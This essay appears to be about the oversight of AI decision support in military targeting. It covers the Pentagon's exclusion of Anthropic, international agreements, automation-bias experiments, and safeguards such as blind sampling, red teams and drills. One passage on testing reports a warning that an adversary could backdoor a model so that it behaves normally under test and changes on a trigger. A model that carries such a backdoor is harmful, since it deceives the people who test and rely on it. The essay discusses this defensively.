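In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals court concluded instead that the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to two earlier problems. Researchers at a government agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The majority thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. The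 dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

The government's technical case was weaker than the ruling might suggest. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited, and the government had dropped the claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

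Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before. The Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they must remove the company's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

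Officials have also described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the two exceptions. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview on 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management would cover much of the software that supports commanders. His description is hard to reconcile with Claude's earlier work inside Maven, or with CNBC's report that Claude supported operations in Iran after the talks had collapsed. Michael may have been referring to different terms, or speaking loosely.

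If the two exceptions were the only limits, they would have done little to protect human judgement in decision support. Staff could still have used Claude to rank 1,000 targets in a day, as long as a person approved each strike.

### Should a supplier's terms limit a government?

The government has a good democratic argument against letting a company veto military operations, because the company's view of a war might then count for more than an elected government's decision. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a technology company's chief executive. CSIS argues on similar grounds that the military should own its most important battle-management software, so that it doesn't depend on company executives' decisions.

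Soldiers also need to know what a tool will do. Suppose a staff has used a model for months to plan the defence of a convoy, and on the night of an attack the model refuses to help because its developer has changed its rules. People could die as a result. To address this danger, Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

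Anthropic could accept all of that and still refuse to sell Claude for certain uses. If both sides know about a limit before signing a contract, the military has time to buy something else. Developers may also know their product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If a manufacturer says its engine is unsafe above a certain temperature, an air force would be foolish to treat the warning as political interference. The comparison is weaker for a ban on surveillance, which is mostly moral and political rather than technical.

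The penalty designation is harder to defend than the Pentagon's decision to stop buying from Anthropic. A customer can normally leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the designation also stops other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon can reply that a ban on direct purchases would achieve little if contractors could still supply it with products that use Claude.

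Suppliers' terms matter mainly because the official rules leave so much out. Such terms are a poor substitute for a law, even when the supplier has the best intentions. They apply only to the supplier's own product, and other companies agreed to supply models after Anthropic refused. The public may never see the terms, and a company under financial pressure can change them.

### Agreements between governments

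Internationally, too, the texts that cover decision support are mostly non-binding promises, while the negotiations most likely to produce binding rules are about weapons.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | No | Yes, by name |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI (December 2024) | No | Yes, as part of military AI |
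| REAIM summit declaration (February 2026) | No | Yes, as part of military AI |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Not yet decided | No |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | A political commitment by allies | Yes |
| UK directive on dependable AI in defence (2024) | On the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | No, if the use is purely military |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias. It addresses the problem of the hurried reviewer more directly than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it is not legally binding.

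The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024, but a new administration was able to change the country's position without having to withdraw from a treaty.

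The General Assembly's 2024 resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, which would include both designing and using a targeting database. States have since exchanged views on the subject, but the Assembly can't impose rules on armed forces.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system that requires a person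 to click "accept".

NATO's principles commit its members to AI that people can trace, understand and switch off. The British directive is more like an internal order, which the Ministry of Defence applies to its own projects, including those that are not weapons. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves as much room for interpretation as the American wording. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office called for an international "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which is so far only a proposal.

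China supports human control in principle, including in a 2021 position paper on military AI. But it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of such a weapon, including a complete lack of human control and no way to stop it once it has started. A weapon with an off switch seems to fall outside that definition, as does nearly all decision-support software. Chinese leaders can therefore back a ban while their armed forces look for software to make up for inexperienced officers.

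The EU AI Act shows what a more precise rule might look like. For high-risk civilian systems, such as software that assesses whether someone can get a loan, the people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits and override its output. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so someone living next to a suspected ammunition store does not get the protection that a loan applicant does. EU governments can defend the exemption by arguing that national security is their own responsibility, but few of them have adopted equally specific rules for military systems.

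### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The clearest written statement from both the United States and China concerns only nuclear weapons. After President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, each government published an account affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither account defined control or described how the other side could check it. The wording covers the decision itself, so it doesn't clearly rule out using AI to prepare the warnings and options that leaders see beforehand.

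Later statements have been broader and vaguer. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. If a chatbot misidentified another ship's cargo, a quick call through the channel might establish what is on board. But the channel does not require either side to check AI-generated intelligence before acting on it.

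Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In its published account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

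If Bessent's version is accurate, it would be the first US-Chinese promise to cover decision support. But "involved" is a weak requirement, since even the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a target were involved in the decision.

### Binding rules or national discretion?

The case for binding rules is that armed forces tend to drop voluntary checks when they are busy. At Minab, target vetting was optional and nobody had to consult the civilian-protection specialists. Policies are also easy to reverse. Trump needed only his signature to replace Biden's memorandum, and a deputy secretary can waive the reviews in Directive 3000.09. A treaty or statute would be harder to set aside, and a treaty could also reassure a government that fears falling behind if it slows down alone.

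Supporters of flexible national policy reply that no single rule suits every decision. "Appropriate" judgement can mean one thing for a planning staff and another for a Patriot crew, whereas a treaty requiring ten minutes of review would make no sense for the crew. Technology also changes faster than treaties do. Diplomats in Geneva took 13 years to reach the start of negotiations, and in that time language models went from not existing in their present form to drafting military plans.

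Verification is the hardest problem for a treaty. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to measure how long an officer spends reviewing a target. Suppose two countries agree that a person will spend at least ten minutes on every AI-recommended target outside emergencies. Inspectors would need access to targeting logs, which are among an army's most closely guarded secrets. The logs might show that a file stayed open for ten minutes without showing that anyone read it. A country could also keep a second copy of the targeting software without the ten-minute timer.

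States sometimes keep rules even when nobody can check that they do. A 1995 agreement banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and armies have largely avoided them even though the agreement has no inspectors. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban, which also lacked inspections. Unverified rules work best when a country gains little by cheating, and a country that broke a rule on human control could gain a great deal from faster targeting.

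This objection is much weaker against national laws. Congress can send auditors with security clearances into an American headquarters to read the logs and interview the officers, without China's agreement. Some checks would also put a military at little disadvantage even if its enemy refused to adopt them. A building that has stood in the same place for ten years will usually still be there ten minutes later, so an analyst has time to find out who uses it. A legislature could require that check for planned strikes on fixed sites and leave commanders more discretion when a missile is already in the air.

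## Which safeguards help people judge machine advice for themselves?

The safeguards with the best experimental support make people look at the evidence, or form their own view, before they accept a machine's answer. Explanations from the software have weaker support and sometimes make people more likely to accept a mistake. Most of the experiments involved doctors, students or paid online participants, so they are a better guide to which safeguards an army should try than to how much each would help in a headquarters. Nearly all the safeguards take staff time, which armed forces buy the software to save.

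### Deciding what to use the software for

The simplest safeguard is not to use software for questions it can't answer well. In CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner, Burtell and Rudner advise commanders to ask about a system's scope, its data and the people who will use it.

Scope means the tasks and conditions for which developers have tested the system. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. CSET also wants commanders to be more suspicious of predictions about people, such as whether a city will revolt, than of predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land. The right scope also depends on the user. A trained intelligence officer may be more likely than a senior commander without that background to notice what a language model left out of a summary.

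Commanders should ask how staff collected the data, how often they update it and what might be missing. For example, one busy radar could send so many reports that staff rely on it too heavily.

Good judgement also depends on how well people understand the system's output, especially under stress. CSET argues that AI may improve decisions but can't replace human judgement. Its paper *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* adds that senior decision-makers should take part in testing the systems they will rely on. A minister who has seen a model give different answers to the same question will probably be more careful with its advice.

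Limiting the scope has a cost, because a staff may have to refuse a tool that would have helped in an emergency.

### Why an explanation is not a check

Designers often try to prevent blind trust by having software explain its recommendations. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in medicine, defence, finance and other fields. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve their decisions. In one of the studies, radiologists saw heatmaps showing which areas of a mammogram had influenced an AI's reading. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas.

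*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. In the experiment, 308 American adults answered eight hard, two-choice factual questions. Each question came with a response from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants did not know this. The table shows how often they chose the right answer.

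| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so the sources may not account for the whole gap.

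In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants had to accept an AI's verdict on a news claim or ask for more research. They could easily check the evidence by opening the underlying documents on the same screen. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

Explanations can help if they make a mistake easy to see. Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave figures that work out to about half. Participants were right 30 per cent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17 per cent when it was consistent. A targeting tool might therefore help more by showing that its evidence is a single nine-year-old image than by writing a fluent paragraph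 about why a building is a naval base.

### Where a claim came from, and who wrote it

A record of origin attaches a source and a date to every claim. For a lorry beside a barn, it might list one satellite photograph from Tuesday noon, a radio signal from somewhere within two miles, and a database entry from 2011 that nobody has checked since. Staff can then spot old data and see when two apparently separate reports come from the same source. The date has to be when somebody observed the object, not when somebody last edited the file. Otherwise, copying an old label into a new database will make the label look new.

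The Theta experiment supports giving people sources, but the sources it used were mostly accurate. At Minab, a link to the database would have led to the same wrong label. Since many people don't open links, the age of the evidence should appear on the target entry itself, and the software should block an entry with an expired check until somebody renews the check. These changes would slow data entry and make the screen more crowded. An analyst may also not have clearance to know who supplied a report, but the system could still show the type of source, its date and its past reliability.

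Labelling AI-written intelligence can help prevent readers from mistaking a chatbot's claim for an analyst's finding, as commanders did with the Chinese ship. A useful label would identify which conclusions came from a model, what material the model had and who checked the conclusions against the original material. The label would also have to stay with the claim when somebody pasted it into a briefing.

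The evidence for labels is indirect. In the West Point experiment, cadets relied less on an adviser described as still in testing, but civilians hardly reacted to the description, so labels may work better on trained readers. Labels take little effort to add, but readers will stop noticing them if every document carries the same one. A report in which a model corrected the spelling needs a different label from one in which a model identified the cargo. Labels could also lead officers to reject sound analysis because a machine produced it.

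### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Officers can reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see, by writing down their own assessment before seeing the software's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated cases and received AI advice either before or after making up their minds. Wrong advice influenced them more when it came first.

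In another experiment described by Romeo and Conti, 199 people chose substitutes for food ingredients. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. These measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants found them demanding and tended to prefer designs that led to worse decisions. An army that chose its software based on users' preferences could therefore choose the wrong design.

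Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has drawbacks. In a study of doctors reading heart traces and scans, seeing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy, although it also made the AI's mistakes more influential. Some doctors who judged first stuck to their own errors, and others trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. Judging first makes most sense when accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a good one, for example when the target might be a ferry.

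A large staff could have a second officer check a sample of the targets. From a list of 1,000, the software could pick 100 at random and show the officer the evidence for each without the label. At ten minutes each, the check would take about 17 hours. If 3 per cent of the list is wrong, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A bad result would give the commander reason to distrust the rest of the list, but it wouldn't identify the other errors.

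Some officers should also search images the software has left unmarked. Romeo and Conti cite experiments in which people found it harder to notice objects the AI had missed than to reject its false alarms.

### Showing doubt and rejected options

Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting the same forecast. One display gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, while the other reports that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version lets an officer ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. Ten past cases would be too few to support a precise figure, as would the five blockades.

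Planning software can also show the options it rejected and what would change their ranking. For the strait, it could show the commander that submarines would replace mining as the best plan if the ferries sailed despite a warning. For the 300 vessels, it could list the 240 it set aside, with a reason for each. The commander could then question the weights and filters as well as the recommendation.

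There is less evidence for these displays than for judging first. In a hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people checked less when a dashboard combined everything about a candidate into a single score, but their decisions were no worse. Other studies found that offering several types of explanation did not help people detect wrong advice. Too much detail can also overload users. An air-defence crew may need only a clear signal that an aircraft's identity is unconfirmed, while planners who have a day can use the full list.

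### A team that argues against the plan

A polished plan can hide weak assumptions, and staff who have spent days on it may not want to look for them. A commander can assign a separate team to find reasons the plan would fail or the target might be civilian. The team needs its own access to the evidence and should report to the commander, not to the plan's author.

AI can help with this work. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, runs a programme called REASON to develop software that challenges analysts' arguments and helps them use evidence better. But a team that relies on the same model and database as the planners may miss the same things.

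A formal team does not guarantee good judgement. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had the unit when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. Commanders can ignore a team even when it is right. Requiring a written answer to each serious objection would make that harder, because later investigators could read the answers. The main drawback is that these teams need experienced officers, whom the planners also want, so armed forces would probably have to reserve the teams for campaign plans and the riskiest strikes.

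### Practising with mistakes and without AI

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. An army could plant typical errors in a training copy of a target list, such as an old label, a duplicated source or a ferry scored as a supply ship. It would have to keep these errors off the live list, because a missed error there could kill someone.

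If a team catches four of 20 planted errors, its measured success rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 44 per cent. One drill can reveal a serious problem, but trainers would need to plant many more errors to compare two teams fairly.

In the hiring experiment, people checked more carefully after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so the question isn't settled. Still, reminding officers that they are responsible looks like a poor substitute for showing them how the system fails. Training should also show where the system succeeds, because in another study in the review, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

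CSET recommends that operators qualify through classroom study and practical experience, and that those whose systems support lethal decisions also pass rigorous exams. Operators would need new training when an update changed the system's typical mistakes.

Staff also need exercises in which they plan and select targets without AI. These exercises prepare them for a network failure and may slow the loss of skills, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways list among the risks of decision support. The US Naval Academy did something similar in 2015 when it resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS.

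These exercises also show how well people do without the software, which an army must know to tell whether the software helps. Nobody knows how often staff need them. One day every three months would take less than 2 per cent of a staff's working year, and the army could then change the interval according to the results.

### Testing, reporting and stopping

Software that works on clean data may fail in a war. A realistic test would include jammed networks, missing reports, decoys, tired users and an opposing team trying to fool the system. It would measure the people and the software together, since an accurate detector is of little use if officers ignore it. Such tests are overdue. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

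Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test models on simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure and in crises that could escalate. They also warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but changes when it meets a particular trigger. Staff therefore need to keep checking a system while it is in use, even if it has passed its tests.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that a headquarters may confirm its own mistakes if it judges the effects of its strikes with the same data used to recommend them. For example, a system that labelled a water tanker as a missile launcher could then record the strike as having destroyed a launcher. Photographs from the ground or hospital reports might expose the error, but Annett and Giordano also warn that a force in a hurry will be tempted to skip such checks. CSET recommends certifying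 whole units frequently or continuously and sending performance data to independent experts.

CSET wants units to have a responsible AI officer, similar to a weapons safety officer. This officer would report failures to a central database that other users and developers could search, so that one unit's mistake doesn't recur in another. CSET also suggests publishing some reports, which could help other armed forces and make it easier to explain an AI failure that another country might mistake for aggression. But people may not report mistakes if they expect punishment, so a unit with no reports isn't necessarily safe.

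Commanders must also be able to stop using a system. CSET says they should be able to reverse a deployment, and should change or end it when conditions make the software less reliable. It cites the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, which can fire without a person approving each shot. Sailors turn on this automatic mode only under strict conditions and by a known procedure.

For a target list, the commander could decide in advance what would trigger a pause, such as too many errors in the blind sample, a new model version or the loss of an important sensor. A named officer could then stop new recommendations without proving that the whole system was faulty. Pausing everything could leave troops without warnings they need, so the officer should be able to stop one function and leave others running. Officers are unlikely to use this authority if they expect to lose their jobs for doing so.

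### What careful checking costs

The staff needed depends mostly on how long each check takes. The table covers 1,000 targets in one day, with people working 12-hour shifts.

| Method | Person-hours | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person for five minutes per target | 83 | 7 |
| Five minutes per target, then two people for an hour on each of the 200 riskiest | 483 | about 40 |
| Two people for an hour per target | 2,000 | about 167 |

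The most careful method needs 24 times as many people as the quickest. But *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also reports that Maven has cut a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20. If that is right, a force could add 167 checkers and still use less than a tenth of the old number. Training the checkers would be harder than finding posts for them, because experienced targeting specialists are scarce. The two people checking each target should work separately, since a second checker who copies the first won't catch any more errors.

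A force can also do much of this work before a war. Five people working eight-hour days could complete the 2,000 hours in ten weeks, and then start again. If 1 per cent of military buildings became civilian each year, about 96 of 1,000 buildings on the list would have become civilian after ten years without checks. With a new check every ten weeks, about one civilian building would be wrongly listed as military at any given time.

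Checks made before a war can establish what a building is, but not who will be inside it on the morning of an attack. A final ten-minute check of each of the roughly 1,000 targets would take another 167 hours, or about 12 hours' work for each of 14 people on the day of the attack.

### "The enemy will not wait"

The main objection to these checks is that an enemy won't wait for them. This is true for some decisions, but a government can choose how quickly to make others.

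| Decision | What sets the pace | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | The missile | Testing, drills and strict rules in advance |
| Striking a launcher that may move | Mostly the enemy | A second source and a quick search for civilians |
| Striking a fixed building | Usually the attacker | A full check, with a final look before the attack |
| Starting or widening a war | Usually the government | Several days of independent review |

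A crew with a minute to respond can't consult a second team, so people must exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they decide where and how the crew may use the system. Planned air strikes allow more time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US planning process takes 72 hours, and they want AI to shorten it. Some of the time saved could go to checking targets.

An attacker that chooses when to start a war can finish checking its targets first. The best argument for haste is surprise, because commanders may leave their headquarters and launchers may scatter once the war starts. The attacker therefore wants to hit as many targets as possible in the first hours. If some targets still aren't ready, it can leave them until the second day and accept that a few may be empty by then.

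Time pressure may also make people worse at checking a machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, notes that research on time pressure and automation bias is mixed and that the effect may depend on the task. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, though less so on a task that required more reasoning.

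An officer who wants to skip a check for lack of time should have to say what harm a delay would cause. An incoming missile is a good reason to skip it, but a schedule of 1,000 targets for the day is not enough by itself, because someone chose that schedule.

### Stricter conditions for strategic choices

Decisions to start a war, widen it or confront a nuclear power need stricter safeguards, because they are hard to reverse and leaders can rarely test the advice they receive against similar cases. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) collects recommendations from an Australian-funded research project on such decisions. Benjamin Zala, one of the researchers, recommends limiting the purposes for which governments use AI-assisted warnings. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, advises against replacing people with machines unless the machines are more accurate,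 partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

The following conditions go further. They are a proposal, not existing law or policy.

- Leaders record their aims, and what would count as failure, before they see a machine's forecast.
- People check every AI-generated claim that could justify the decision against the original evidence, and find support for it from a different kind of source.
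- Staff put the question to several models many times and report the full range of answers.
- An independent team presents the case against acting to the leaders in person.
- Unless an attack is under way or imminent, leaders wait at least 24 hours after the final advice. Where it is safe, they use that time to ask the other government for its account.
- Approval expires after 30 days or when the war's aims change, and leaders must then decide again.
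- A committee of legislators with security clearances receives the records.

A government that waits a day could lose the advantage of surprise, and asking the other side for its account could reveal the government's suspicions. In some crises, forces could use the time to take easily reversed steps, such as moving aircraft away from vulnerable bases, although an opponent might see those as preparations to attack. Leaders could also abuse the exception for an imminent attack, so they should have to record why they could not wait. The committee could then compare their reasons with the evidence they had.
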